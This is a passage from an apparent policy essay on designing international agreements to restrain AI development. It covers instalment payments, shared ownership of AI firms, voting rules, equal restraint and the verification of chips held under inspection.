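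Instalments reduce the risk for both sides. In another invented example, holding back costs a state 3 at the start of every year for 20 years. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total cost is about 38.5 in today's terms. A single payment of 100 at the end is worth only 35.8 today, so the state should refuse it even if payment is certain. If the promiser pays 5 at the end of each year, the state should continue as long as it thinks the chance of the next payment is at least 63 percent. If a payment fails to arrive, the state has lost only the cost of one year's restraint.

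That last step assumes that a state can catch up after holding back for a year, which might not be possible in AI, especially if leading systems help build their successors. Instalments also require each side to check the other's behaviour at least once per instalment, and a state can comply with the visible part of a deal while working on something else, as North Korea did. Starting with smaller steps, when a lost year matters least, would help somewhat. Scher and colleagues propose this approach, with transparency measures first and the full limits later.

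Shared ownership could spare the promiser from having to decide each year whether to pay. Recipients might hold shares in AI companies, which Dennis and colleagues include among their options, or own part of a joint laboratory. Their income would rise with the technology's success, and nobody would have to guess its value in advance. Existing owners would have to accept a smaller share or receive compensation, so the promiser's taxpayers might end up buying the shares.

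Ownership is also secure only while the country where the assets are held chooses to protect it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. A rival offered shares registered in California will remember that. Holding the assets in a neutral country, or having each side hold something valuable that belongs to the other, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

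Owners will want votes as well as income. An AI body could copy the seabed regime's blocking votes, but its founders would have to decide what happens when members disagree. At the International Seabed Authority, deadlock over the rules has delayed mining. If an AI body had to vote before anyone could stop a dangerous project, deadlock would let the project continue. Requiring a vote before a project could proceed would be safer, but the leading country would be the least willing to accept it.

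For a main rival, none of this is likely to be enough without security terms. The most direct is equal restraint, in which the promiser accepts the same limits on training and military use as the recipient. This would reduce L, because a state loses less by holding back when its rival does too. But the leading state would have to give up more than money. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. Many Americans see that lead as their best protection against China, and Bessent defended it in the same interview in which he praised the agreement with Xi.

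The recipient could also keep the ability to restart if the other side broke its word, by holding its chips in its own data centres under inspection and keeping its engineers employed on permitted work. This would make the promise easier to trust, but the promiser would worry about how quickly the recipient could build a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues recognise this risk in letting countries keep their chips. Destroying the chips would give everyone more warning of any attempt to build such a system, but the recipient would then have to rely on other governments to keep their promises, much as Ukraine did after its last warheads had gone to Russia.
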